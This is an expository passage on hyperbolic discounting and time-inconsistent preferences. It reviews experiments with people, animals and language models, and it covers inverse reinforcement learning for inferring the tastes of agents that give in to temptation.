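*Restricting Temptations*, a brain-imaging study of commitment, used a task that comes closer still to Alice's walk. Men chose between seeing a mildly appealing erotic image immediately and a more appealing one after a delay. In one condition, the first image remained available throughout the wait. A man who waited and then gave in would get the same small reward he had turned down at the start, only later. Every trial lasted equally long, so giving in saved no time. He also knew the length of the delay when he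 made his choice.

Giving up halfway can be reasonable when the delay is unknown. In Walter Mischel's tests, young children could have one treat at any time or two if they waited for the experimenter to come back. A child who waited for several minutes and then ate the single treat had taken a dominated option, at least in hindsight. But the children did not know how long the wait would be, so a child with consistent preferences might expect a short wait at first and give up on realising that it could be long.

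Animals also make dominated choices for reasons that have little to do with distance. Zentall (2020), in *Enhancing "self-control"*, describes a task in which choosing A brings one portion of food and ends the trial, while choosing B brings a portion just as quickly and lets the animal then have the portion at A as well. Cleaner fish and parrots soon learned to choose B, but several species of primates did not learn to do so within 100 trials, and pigeons came to prefer A.

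Zentall and his colleagues first suspected that the pigeons preferred A because every trial ended with food there, whichever option they chose. When they changed the task so that this was no longer true, the birds chose A less often but still did not learn to prefer B. They learned to prefer B only when the experimenters put 20 seconds between the choice and the first portion. In a related experiment, pigeons had trouble learning to choose two pellets over one when a single peck produced either immediately, but they learned to do so when they had to peck ten times.

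The extra delay helped here, as it had with Rachlin and Green's birds, but Zentall doubts that crossing hyperbolic curves explain these results. In the pellet task both rewards came equally soon, so no discount function would make the single pellet worth more. He suggests instead that immediate food leads to impulsive choices. An experimenter looking for Alice's detour must therefore show both that the animal made a dominated choice and that it had preferred something better when it passed the first opportunity.

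A variant of the snack experiment could test this in people. An experimenter could offer a chocolate bar today to people who plan to have fruit tomorrow, then offer them the same bar tomorrow in place of the fruit. Anyone who turned down the first bar for the sake of the fruit but ate the second would have made the same choice as Alice.

### Tastes that change unpredictably

Several economists accept that people's answers look hyperbolic but deny that people discount hyperbolically. Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused preferences" for a broad class of explanations, all of which imply that people are more likely to choose a pleasure when it is immediate than when all the options are delayed by the same amount. The explanations differ on whether the person's preferences are really inconsistent and whether the person has any reason to want a commitment.

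Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji (2002), in *Can We Really Observe Hyperbolic Discounting?*, propose that people know how much they want something today but are uncertain how much they will want it later. In their model, agents discount exponentially at about 4 per cent a year, and their tastes vary at random from day to day. All of them prefer 11 units of a good in 101 days to 10 units in 100 days. But in one simulation, 52 per cent take the 10 units when they are available today, because they happen to want the good strongly that day.

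Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji tested this account by offering students at the University of Minnesota 180 minutes of video games over three days, two weeks later. The students could fix the time at 60 minutes a day or stay free to divide it as they liked. Either way, they had to come to the laboratory on all three days. Exponential discounters should want the freedom, since their tastes may change, while people who know that they overindulge should usually want the fixed schedule. Twenty of the 23 students chose to stay free.

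Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji acknowledge that naive hyperbolic discounters would also choose freedom, because they don't expect to overindulge. The researchers add that most of the students then spread their minutes almost evenly, which does not look like overindulgence. Still, the choices of 23 students about how to play video games are a small basis for a conclusion about most people.

On Alice's map, changing tastes can produce the detour by chance. She passes D1 without much appetite for a donut, feels a craving on the way and stops at D2. Her preferences are not time-inconsistent in this case, because she has learned something new. She would also have reason not to have D2 locked, in case a craving came. But because cravings come and go, they would not explain why a walker took this path day after day. Random changes in appetite are also a poor explanation for the behavior of Rachlin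 and Green's pigeons, which invariably took the small reward when it was immediate.

### Delays that look alike

Rubinstein argues that people choose between delayed rewards by comparing their amounts and delays, rather than by multiplying utilities by weights. They first check whether one option is both larger and sooner. If neither is, they check whether the options are similar in amount or in delay, and if they are similar in only one, they decide by the other. Ten years and eleven years seem similar, so people choose the larger sum, but today and a year from now seem different, so they have to find another way to decide.

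His three experiments used pairs of questions for which hyperbolic discounting and similarity give different predictions.

| Choice | Share choosing the later option |
|---|---|
| $467 in June 2004, or $607.07 a year later | 55% |
| $467 on 16 June 2005, or $467.39 a day later | 46% |
| Four payments of $997, or four of $1,000, each a month later | 66% |
| $997 on 1 November, or $1,000 on 1 December | 46% |
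| A stereo in 60 days for $960, or a day later for $2 less | 57% |
| A stereo tomorrow for $1,080, or 60 days later for $120 less | 69% |

In the last two rows, more people accepted $120 for a 60-day delay starting tomorrow than accepted $2 for a one-day delay in two months' time. A hyperbolic discounter demands at least as much for a day's delay now as for a day's delay in two months, so one who refuses the $2 should also refuse the $120. On Rubinstein's account, $960 and $958 look alike, so some people ignored the $2 saving and chose the earlier date.

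The first two rows work the same way. Someone who won't wait a day in 2005 for 39 cents should want at least 365 times as much, or $142.35, to wait the whole preceding year. The actual premium was $140.07.

The results count against hyperbolic discounting as a complete theory of how people answer questions about money, but only about a quarter of the students who answered both stereo questions gave the pair of answers it rules out. In the first experiment, a different group of students answered each question, and both groups split almost evenly.

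Comparing options by similarity can still produce the detour. At the start, D1 is 4 steps away and the cafe is 10. If these distances seem similar to Alice, she decides by the food and chooses the cafe. At the turning, D2 is 1 step away and the cafe is 5. If these distances no longer seem similar, she weighs the food against the distance and may choose the donut. She would never choose D2 over D1 directly, because D1 offers the same donut sooner. Alice doesn't predict her later choices under this procedure, so it gives her no reason to want D2 locked.

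### Blurred forecasts

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that a perfectly patient agent can behave like a hyperbolic discounter if its estimates of future rewards get noisier with delay. The agent forms these estimates by imagining the rewards. It sensibly gives less weight to a noisier estimate and relies more on what such rewards are usually worth.

If the usual value is zero and the variance of the noise is proportional to the delay t, the agent on average values a reward at its true utility multiplied by 1/(1 + αt), where α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one step divided by the variance of the rewards. This is the hyperbola, with α in place of k. The agent's ranking changes as the rewards approach because its estimates of them become less noisy.

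Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment with monkeys in support of their theory of imperfect foresight. In an abstract choice task on a computer, the monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent a second. In a task with the same timing that resembled foraging, they hardly discounted at all. Imperfect foresight explains the difference, since monkeys understand foraging. The theory also predicts that people will seem more patient if they are experienced or have time to think.

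With α = 1 and an average meal worth zero, the forecasts are the values in Alice's original table, so on average she takes the detour. But this result depends on the value m that she expects an average meal to have. For her to take the detour, the cafe has to be worth between m + 2.2(6 − m) and m + 3(6 − m). With m = 3, the range falls from 13.2–18 to 9.6–12, and a walker heading for a lunch worth 16 would reach the cafe.

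Because this Alice is perfectly patient, she loses nothing by taking the detour and eating the same donut two steps later. She ends up worse off only because she underestimates the lunch when she reaches the turning. She does not want D2 locked, since she expects to know more by the time she gets there, and a better description of the lunch would help her more than a lock.

If imperfect foresight is the problem, practice should also help. Ainslie and Herrnstein's results with pigeons are hard to reconcile with this. The birds had months of experience with two amounts of grain, and most still took the smaller one when it was immediate. However, Gabaix and Laibson expect imperfect foresight to operate alongside true present bias and do not claim that it explains everything.

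### Difficult sums

Most people can't work out exactly what $50 in a year is worth to them today. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that people approximate, and that their approximations respond too little to the length of the delay, so they discount too much over short delays and too little over long ones. This pattern looks like hyperbolic discounting.

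Their main test removes delays from the problem. Participants state what $50 is worth after it shrinks by 4 per cent 12 times, with the money to be received immediately. The correct answer is $30.64, regardless of a person's patience or self-control. Participants' answers were too low when there were only one or two steps and too high when there were many. The pattern was nearly the same as with real delays, and people who made larger errors in this test tended to show more of the pattern when the delays were real, with a correlation of 0.34.

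People's answers also looked more hyperbolic when they were unsure of them and when the experimenters described the delays and payments in a more complicated way. Enke and colleagues attribute about 85 per cent of the decreasing impatience in their data to mistakes of this kind. In the task without delays, fitting the β–δ model gave β = 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias.

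When Enke and colleagues moved both payments further into the future by the same amount, people became more patient. This effect was sizeable, but it was no stronger in people who were unsure of their answers or in the more complicated questions, and it did not appear in the task without delays. Miscalculation therefore explains much of the curve's shape but apparently not the reversal.

The same finding implies that miscalculation would not lead Alice to take the detour if her errors depend only on the gap between two delays and not on how far away both rewards are. If she thinks lunch is worth walking six steps further than D1, she will also think it is worth walking four steps further than D2, however badly she calculates. She therefore passes D1 only if she will also pass D2. She also has no use for a commitment, because her mistakes are no worse when the donut is close.

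Enke and colleagues estimated how people discount money and did not set out to measure how they discount pleasure or effort. Their results weaken the case for inferring Alice's behaviour from a curve fitted to questions about dollars. They cast much less doubt on the evidence from experiments with snacks and work, in which people changed their plans when the day came.

### Discount curves fitted to language models

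In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between a sum of money now and another sum after a delay. From the answers, they estimated how large the delayed sum had to be for a model to be indifferent between the two. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a hyperbola fitted these estimates closely, and better than an exponential curve did.

The model's answers are evidence about the shape of its discount curve, but not about whether its preferences reverse over time, because each question is separate and the model does not wait between answers. In Halevy's terms, the answers can show that the model's choices are not stationary, but not that it would make a plan, carry out part of it and then abandon the rest. People, who do wait, often show one of these patterns without the other.

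The curve may not reflect a preference about time. A model trained on human writing may reproduce the answers people usually give, or it may use a rough approximation, as people do in the task of Enke and colleagues. Giving the model the same problem with shrinking sums instead of delays would help separate these possibilities. If the curve stayed the same, the delay would not be its cause.

Even a model with a truly hyperbolic discount function would take the detour only if it measured delays from the current moment at every step. A model that acts over many steps can often still read its earlier reasoning and plan, so it might keep valuing the donut at D2 as it did at the start and walk past. It might also recalculate at the turning, as Alice does, or predict that it will and take another route, as Beth does. A test would have to let the model move one step at a time on a map with both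 stores, and record both its initial plan and where it stopped.

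## Choices observed in ordinary life

The closest everyday counterpart to Alice's walk is ordering lunch at a cafeteria, either hours ahead or just before eating. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating* (VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein, 2016) reports three studies of this choice, two among employees of Humana, an American health-care company, and one among university students.

### Lunch ordered ahead

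The first study covered 1,389 past online orders from 394 employees, who could order from 7 am and collect their lunch between 11 am and 2 pm. Each extra hour between ordering and collection was associated with 31 to 38 fewer calories, in lunches that averaged 551. But the employees chose when to order, so those who meant to eat lightly may have ordered early for that reason.

In the second study, VanEpps and colleagues set the ordering times themselves. Each employee had to order before 10 am for two weeks and between 11 am and 1 pm for another two, in a random sequence. The 296 participants placed 1,134 orders. Early orders averaged 568 calories and late ones 598, a difference of 5 per cent that falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.086). The first wave of participants showed no significant effect, so the researchers recruited a second, labelled the low-calorie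 meals for them and pooled the results. Adding participants after a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely.

The third study gave 195 students a free lunch. Half of them, chosen at random, ordered before a morning class, and the rest ordered after it, when the food was waiting outside the room. The early group ordered 890 calories on average, compared with 999 for the late group (p < 0.01). Both groups chose similar sandwiches, and most of the difference came from drinks, side dishes and desserts. The early group was about as satisfied with the meal as the late group and left no more food uneaten.

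The effect was proportionally about twice as large when the late orders were for immediate eating. Humana's kitchen needed 30 minutes even for a late order, so the second study compared "soon" with "later", and only the third compared "now" with "later". VanEpps and colleagues think this difference fits the β–δ formula well. It also fits the hyperbola, which is steepest over the shortest delays. But the students also had free food and larger lunches, so immediacy may not fully explain the difference.

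Hunger is the main rival explanation. Students who ordered after class rated their hunger at 4.89 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.46 for those who ordered before it. A person with consistent preferences may sensibly order more when they are hungrier than they expected. The researchers estimate that hunger accounted for about 25 of the calories, but the margin of error runs from zero to about 70. They also point out that time of day did not predict calories in the first study after controlling for the delay. This is weak evidence against hunger, because people who ordered early in the day nearly always had a long delay too, so a regression can hardly separate the two effects.

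There seems to be no independent replication of these studies. *When 'Healthier' Choices Fail to Improve Health* appears to describe the second study again and to conclude, more pessimistically, that a relatively healthier choice may not cut calories enough to matter medically.

The results support Alice's change of mind at the turning. They provide no evidence about the rest of her story, because nobody in the cafeteria turned down a dessert at ten o'clock and then ordered the same one at noon.

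### Paying more for the same visits

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) comes closer to documenting a dominated choice. The study uses records of every visit by 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. At the two more expensive clubs, a monthly contract with unlimited visits cost between $70 and $85, and a ten-visit pass cost $100. A member paying $80 a month therefore had to come eight times a month to match the pass's price of $10 per visit.

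Members who paid the full monthly fee came 4.36 times a month on average during their first six months, paying $17.27 a visit. Four out of five would have paid less for the same visits with passes. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614 out of $1,423 spent.

The parallel with Alice is fairly close. The pass corresponds to D1 and regular exercise to the cafe. The member turns down the cheap pass to exercise regularly, then makes only the few visits it would have covered, at a higher price. However, the contract is a mistake only for someone who could have known how rarely they would come.

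Members do seem to expect more of themselves. DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, and those who used a gym expected to go 9.5 times in the following month. Average attendance at the three clubs was 4.17. At 9.5 visits, the monthly contract is the right choice. When the researchers asked all 48 to imagine that they would go only five times a month, 30 chose the pass. (The people in the mall were not members of the three clubs, so nobody compared a person's forecast with that person's own visits.)

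A sophisticated member might also choose the monthly contract. Exercise is unpleasant now and beneficial later, so she knows she will be tempted to stay at home. Once she has paid the flat fee, each visit costs nothing extra, which makes her more likely to go. She might accept $17 a visit as the price of this commitment.

Members' delays in cancelling are evidence against this explanation. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled by letter or in person. On average, 2.31 full months passed between the last visit and the end of the contract, costing the member $187, and one member in five waited at least four months. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a sophisticated member with β = 0.8 who had stopped going would delay less than six days on average, assuming that on one day in five the effort of cancelling was no worse than losing $10.

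A naive gym member can put off cancelling for months, for the same reason that Akerlof put off mailing his parcel. She waits for a day when cancelling is unusually easy. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's simulation, where each day of delay wastes $1 and the trouble of cancelling varies a little around $15, a naive member with β = 0.7 waits about as long as real members did. If the trouble varies much more from day to day, easy days come sooner and the simulated delay is too short to match theirs.

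The annual contract is a useful comparison because it expired automatically. Annual members attended more often at first, so more of them should have wanted to stay. Yet monthly members, who paid extra to be able to leave at any time, were 17 per cent more likely to be enrolled after 14 months.

Most of the other explanations account for only part of this. Members may forget to cancel, but that does not explain why they overpaid while they were still going. Sales staff may have pushed the monthly contract or kept quiet about the pass, but many members of one health insurance plan still chose the monthly contract and paid $10.31 a visit, even though the plan had told them in writing that they could pay $6.

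One other explanation remains possible, which is that gym members have no present bias but overestimate how efficiently they will get things done, including exercising and cancelling. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this would produce the same behaviour. Their data are therefore stronger evidence that people mispredict what they will do than that they discount hyperbolically.

### Deadlines that students set for themselves

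Experiments have found mixed effects of deadlines on performance, although a deadline should help people who put off unpleasant tasks, as it helped the student in Kleinberg and Oren's example. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) hired university students to proofread texts over three weeks for at most $10. According to *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015), the students performed better when they could set themselves intermediate deadlines. Burger, Charness and Lynham paid students to study and found that deadlines chosen by the experimenters lowered performance.

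In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) asked 278 students at New York University to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words in their own time. Some students had one week to finish one list for $20, and others had two weeks to finish three lists for $15 each. In both versions, some students had only the final deadline and others could choose earlier ones. The three-list version also had a group with evenly spaced deadlines. Students who missed a deadline lost the payment for that list.

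Many students who could choose deadlines set binding ones, but students with deadlines finished no more lists than those without, and no earlier. Many began shortly before the deadline and made mistakes. The software showed that a list contained an error but not where, so students who started late often failed. Students who gave up on one list usually abandoned the rest.

Students who described themselves as less conscientious were more likely to set deadlines and tended to finish later. Bisin and Hyndman treat low conscientiousness as a sign of present bias, but this is a rough measure because people can be careless for other reasons. These students procrastinated when they had one list, but with three lists and no deadlines they did about as well as everyone else. They apparently had ways of controlling themselves that they did not count on when they asked for deadlines. A deadline also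 took away the chance to wait for a quieter day.

### Who accepts a commitment

Freeman writes in a review of this literature that usually only a minority of people want a free commitment device, and cites figures of 28 and 35 per cent. The figures match the original papers but measure different things.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that restricted withdrawals, and 202 of them (28.4 per cent) opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to accept. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the clients who received the offer than in the comparison group. Take-up also depends on the product. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, a summary of another Philippine study, reports take-up of 27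 per cent for an account with fixed instalments and 42 per cent for one that restricted withdrawals.

Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2010), in *Self-Control and the Development of Work Arrangements*, report pilot data from an Indian data-entry firm. Workers there earned a fixed rate for each correct entry. On some days they could set themselves a target, and if they missed it they earned only half the rate. Meeting the target brought no bonus, so any target above zero was a dominated contract. Workers chose such a target 35 per cent of the time. This figure is a share of choices, so it could mean that about a third of the workers always chose one, or that all of them did so about a third of the time.

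The full experiment lasted 13 months, and the share was 36 per cent. J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India* gives the sample as 102 employees. A worker who sets a target, like Beth when she takes the longer route, deliberately accepts a worse option to control a later self. This seems to have worked, since output rose by about 6 per cent for those who accepted. Workers also produced 8 per cent more on paydays than at the start of the weekly pay cycle. Kaur and colleagues would need a discount rate of 4 per cent a day to explain this with exponential discounting.

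Workers chose targets at similar rates on the evening before work and on the morning itself, which fits the hyperbola badly. A hyperbolic worker should want a target more on the evening before, when the effort is further away. The β–δ formula can explain the result if "now" lasts only an hour or so, because the day's work is still in the future even in the morning. Kaur and colleagues also suggest that workers knew more about their commute and the speed of the network by the morning. When there was little such uncertainty, workers did choose targets more often on the evening before.

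### Why people turn commitment down

A person who declines a free commitment may have no self-control problem, or may have one and not know it. Alice would see no point in locking D2, and neither would an exponential discounter. A sophisticated person may also decline, because the commitment could stop them from switching to a better option if circumstances change.

Suppose a student with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 has a job to finish this weekend. Doing it normally lowers her utility by 5 on Saturday or 6 on Sunday. On Saturday she discounts Sunday's loss to 4.8, so she waits. On Friday she would rather work on Saturday, and a Saturday deadline would leave her 1 better off. But if something urgent comes up on Saturday, doing the job that day lowers her utility by 15, and the deadline leaves her 9 worse off. A sophisticated student accepts the deadline only if the chance of an emergency is below 10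 per cent. A naive student expects to work on Saturday anyway, and a time-consistent one would, so both decline if there is any chance of an emergency.

Acceptance is ambiguous too. Bisin and Hyndman's students asked for deadlines that did not help them, and many of the Indian workers tried targets early on, apparently out of curiosity. The choice became closely tied to the payday effect only with experience. After two months, workers with a strong payday effect were 20 percentage points, or 73 per cent, more likely to set a target than those with a weak one, which implies rates of roughly 47 and 27 per cent. So even workers who slackened noticeably when payday was far off declined to set a target about half the time, and some of them may have been naive.

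### Telling a naive person from a consistent one

Records of spending and saving cannot distinguish a naive, present-biased person from a consistent one, according to a proof by Blow and colleagues that Freeman cites. Someone who keeps spending more than planned leaves the same record as someone who is impatient and planned to spend that much. A single completion date is also ambiguous, because a student who hands in work on the last day may have planned to.

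The table shows what three other kinds of observation would reveal if costs and tastes were stable and known in advance.

| Observation | Consistent person | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of a free commitment | No reason to accept | No reason to accept | May accept |
| Forecast compared with later behaviour | They match | They can differ | They match |
| Adding a completion date that goes unused | No change | Same time or later | Same time or earlier |

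Only the last two rows can separate the naive person from the consistent one. Forecasts have to come from the same people whose behaviour the researcher then records, and in the gym study they did not. Freeman warns that even when they do, asking for a forecast may change what people do, and a wrong forecast may reflect some other kind of overconfidence. After their second study, VanEpps and colleagues asked their Humana participants a similar question. Of 261 people, 227 thought they ordered equally healthy lunches early and late, although a difference of 30 calories is easy to miss. The 27 who thought they ordered healthier lunches in advance did choose about 108 fewer calories when they ordered early.

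The last row describes Freeman's own test, which needs no forecasts. He notes that experiments on task completion, including Bisin and Hyndman's, had not used their data to distinguish naive from sophisticated people.

Their data would be hard to use in this way, because a student's other commitments change from day to day. Suppose a consistent person can do a job on Saturday with 5 units of effort or on Tuesday with 6, and chooses Saturday. If Monday becomes available too, and the job will take either 1 or 9 units then with equal probability, she waits, because her expected effort falls to 3.5. If Monday turns out badly, she does the job on Tuesday, later than before and without using the added date, as a naive person might. Freeman avoids this problem with the example of a statistics assignment that has an easy, medium or hard version depending on the day, with the versions announced beforehand.

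## What an observer can infer from the detour

An observer who wants to know what Alice values has to explain her route as well as her purchase. A receipt from D2 would show only that she bought a donut, but her route shows that she passed an identical one at D1 and walked five steps towards the cafe before turning off.

Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. They observe an agent's actions and infer the rewards it was pursuing. Economists do much the same under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and scenery. In the standard framework of both fields, the agent discounts exponentially at a single rate and makes the best choice,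 apart from some randomness the observer cannot explain.

An observer who uses this framework and knows the two stores are identical can explain the stop at D2 in two ways. Alice may have slipped on her way to the cafe, or she may prefer donuts and have slipped earlier, when she passed D1. If she stops at D2 day after day, the observer will tend to conclude that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues compare this to a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could accurately predict that the person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

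*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* demonstrates the mistake in a simulation. Its agent has an impulsive system that likes donuts and a deliberate one that prefers a kale smoothie and incurs a penalty for overruling the first. With the settings used, when the two snacks are equally far away, the agent takes the donut if they are at most one step away and the smoothie if they are further. Even with plenty of simulated walks and the true discount rates, the standard method inferred that the agent liked donuts, because walks that began near the donut ended there. An assistant relying on this inference would offer the agent a donut rather than nothing, although the deliberate system would prefer nothing.

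### Inferring tastes, beliefs and discounting together

Evans and colleagues replace the single near-optimal agent with a large family of possible agents. Each has five properties:

- the utility it gets from each restaurant
- its beliefs about which restaurants are open
- its type, which is naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all
- its discount parameter k
- its noise parameter α, which sets how often it slips

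The observer gives every combination a prior probability, then uses the planning rule to calculate how likely an agent of that kind would be to take the observed path. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(agent | path) ∝ P(path | agent) × P(agent)

The priors are uniform over limited ranges. The program divides each range into a grid of values and tries every combination.

If Alice knows that both stores are open and identical, the model explains her path by either a very high level of noise or naive planning. Noise alone is a weak explanation for such a purposeful walk, since a walker who chose at random among three directions at each of six steps would take this exact path once in 729 walks on average.

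If Alice is naive, the lunch must be worth more to her than a donut, but not so much more that she would walk past D2. The limits depend on k, which the observer does not know. The limits for the plain donut on the original map are as follows.

| k per step | Value of the lunch, in donuts |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 to 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.2 to 3 |
| 3 | 2.38 to 4 |
| Extremely large | 2.5 to 5 |

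An observer can therefore infer little about k from Alice's path except that k is above 0.2. But whatever k is, a naive hyperbolic walker who takes this path values the lunch at between 1.67 and 5 donuts, so the observer can be confident that Alice prefers the lunch to the donut.

Beth's longer route is harder to interpret if it passes a closed noodle shop. She may be avoiding the temptation of D2, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. In the model, if she strongly believes that the shop is open, her path is most likely when she also values noodles highly, but if she knows that it is closed, the value she puts on noodles makes no difference. The temptation explanation requires a balance between k and the cafe's utility, because Beth takes the long way only for a middle range of utilities.

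An observer can also use the model to combine evidence from several walks. In one example, an agent eats at a branch of a donut chain twice and takes Beth's long route to the cafe once. Evans and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, although it chose donuts more often. With a model that lacks time inconsistency, the observer would infer that the agent prefers donuts and would have to treat the trip to the cafe as noise, which makes predictions of future choices vague. The 0.59 probability depends on the priors, and it rises if the observer starts out thinking high noise is less likely.

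### How people explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues tested these conclusions against the judgements of ordinary people, assuming that people are good at working out what others want in familiar situations. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* provides some independent support for the comparison. It reports that participants' inferences about other people's tastes matched those of a model that works backwards from choices. The participants did not expect those people to choose perfectly.

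The 120 participants in the first experiment knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks suggesting that it preferred the cafe. Some then saw Alice's path and others saw Beth's, and they rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The other three explanations were that the agent wanted variety, liked a long walk or preferred the donut store. The researchers had made the temptation explanation easy to find by telling participants so much about the agent and including temptation on the list.

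In the second experiment, participants had no information about the agent's tastes or knowledge, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. This time the two donut stores might differ in quality, and the noodle shop was closed. Participants mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. One wrote of the agent on Alice's path, "He did not know there was a closer location". The model's three most plausible explanations for each path were the same as the participants'.

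Evans and colleagues explain that temptation does worse here because it works only for a narrow range of utilities. The original map can show how much this matters. Suppose a donut is worth 6, k is 1, and the cafe is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 30. A naive Alice who knows that D1 is open eats at D2 only if the cafe is worth between 13.2 and 18, which is 16 per cent of the range. If she thinks D1 is closed, she eats at D2 whenever the cafe is worth less than 18, or 60 per cent of the range. (For part of that range, she too sets out for the cafe and changes her mind at the turning.)

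If the observer initially considers the two beliefs equally likely, seeing the path raises the probability that the agent thinks D1 is closed from 50 to 79 per cent. If the observer starts at 5 per cent, the probability rises only to about 16 per cent. The first two experiments therefore don't conflict, because only participants in the first knew that the agent was well informed.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks described above and judged whether the agent preferred the cafe or the donut store. Of these, 27 (54 per cent) chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's figure of 0.59 and conclude that people, like the model, consider more than what an agent chooses most often.

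This is weak evidence. The reported 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 7 points includes 50 per cent, so the result could be an even split. The interval also looks too narrow. Seven points is about one standard error for a simple random sample of 50, so the usual 95 per cent interval would be about 14 points either way, or from 40 to 68 per cent.

The two figures also measure different things, since 54 per cent is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59 per cent confident that the agent preferred the cafe and had given the likelier answer, all 50 would have said the cafe. The 54 per cent result counts against the idea that nearly everyone assumes the most frequent choice is the favourite, but people who were guessing would have produced it too.

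### Observations that would separate the explanations

At least six explanations fit Alice's path, and an observer cannot distinguish between them from a single walk. The table shows what to expect under each explanation in three further situations.

| Explanation | She learns that D1 is open | The cafe is closed and she knows it | She makes the same trip every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, and tempted at D2 | Still eats at D2 | Eats at D1 | Eats at D2 each time |
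| Wanted a donut but thought D1 was closed | Eats at D1 | Eats at D2 | Eats at D2 until she finds out |
| Prefers the donuts at D2 | Still eats at D2 | Eats at D2 | Eats at D2 each time |
| Wants variety | No clear change | Depends on her last few meals | Changes restaurants |
| Likes the walk | No clear change | Eats at D2, or walks further | Takes long routes elsewhere too |
| Slipped | Usually avoids D2 | Usually eats at D1 | Eats at D2 only occasionally |

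Closing the cafe is a particularly useful way to test whether Alice is naive or prefers the donuts at D2. With no better lunch to aim for, a naive Alice goes to D1, while an Alice who prefers D2's donuts still goes to D2. Moving D2 one step further down its side street also separates the two explanations. If the cafe is worth 16 and k is 1, a naive Alice no longer turns off toward D2, while an Alice who came for its donuts would probably walk the extra step.

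A wish for variety could explain why someone buys a donut after two lunches at the cafe, but not why they ignore the nearer store. An observer would have to combine it with another motive, such as a wish to see a different street.

Alice might also be new to the area. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching an agent that is still learning to act well. They consider agents whose accumulated losses from learning stay limited and agents whose behaviour gradually becomes nearly optimal. For each kind, they prove guarantees for certain methods of inferring the agent's rewards, or prove that no such guarantee is possible.

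A newcomer's detours should disappear with experience, but so might those of a naive person who learns to expect temptation. An observer could still tell them apart by their later routes. A newcomer with consistent preferences would settle on the shortest way to D1 or the cafe, while Alice, once she expects temptation, might start taking Beth's longer route.

None of these tests can establish that the discount function is hyperbolic. A walker who discounts exponentially, but discounts donuts more steeply than lunches, can take the same detour, as the experiments on discounting suggested, and would behave like the naive Alice in every column of the table. Asking each walker at the start where she expects to eat would not distinguish them, because both would name the cafe.

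### Limits that remain with unlimited data

More observations can rule out explanations, but some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the discount function and sees every choice the agent would make. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves how much ambiguity remains.

An agent's best plan changes over time under hyperbolic discounting, so following the discount function can mean more than one thing. The agent may be naive, sophisticated or resolute. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start.

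In the gym example, joining has a utility of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit one step later +30. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

| Policy | At the gym | On the original map, cafe worth 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Joins and exercises | Cafe by the short route |
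| Naive | Joins and goes home | D2 |
| Sophisticated | Does not join | Cafe by the 12-step route |

All three policies lead to the same path under exponential discounting. But under hyperbolic discounting, agents with identical tastes and the same k can take three different paths, so the observer has to know or assume which policy the agent follows.

Suppose the observer knows that the agent is naive. If the agent makes mistakes according to the softmax rule, the observer can infer from the frequency of its choices how much better one action is than another at each point, but not anything that raises or lowers the value of all the available actions equally. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only information the observer lacks, and that the same holds for a sophisticated agent.

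An exponential agent's choices leave a similar gap, but it doesn't matter if the observer only wants to know the best plan at the agent's own discount rate, because all the rewards that fit the choices lead to the same best plan. The gap can matter with a hyperbolic agent because an adviser may want to know what would be best for the person under consistent, exponential discounting.

An example with two donuts shows why the choices may not settle this. One donut has a utility of 1 and no after-effects. The other has a utility of 6 immediately and −10 one step later. To someone with k = 1 who is about to eat, the second is worth 6 − 5 = 1, the same as the first, so she chooses each donut over nothing equally often. But an adviser who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 values the second donut at 6 − 9 = −3, and so would recommend the first and advise against the second.

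Watching her from further away does not solve the problem if any step can have its own utility, because the observer can then always make the two donuts produce the same behaviour. One step away, the mild donut is worth 0.5 and the other −0.33, so she would set out only for the mild one if the step itself had no utility. But if the step towards the other donut has a utility of 0.5, she takes it just as readily. She plans to go home without eating, and then faces the same temptation when she reaches the donut.

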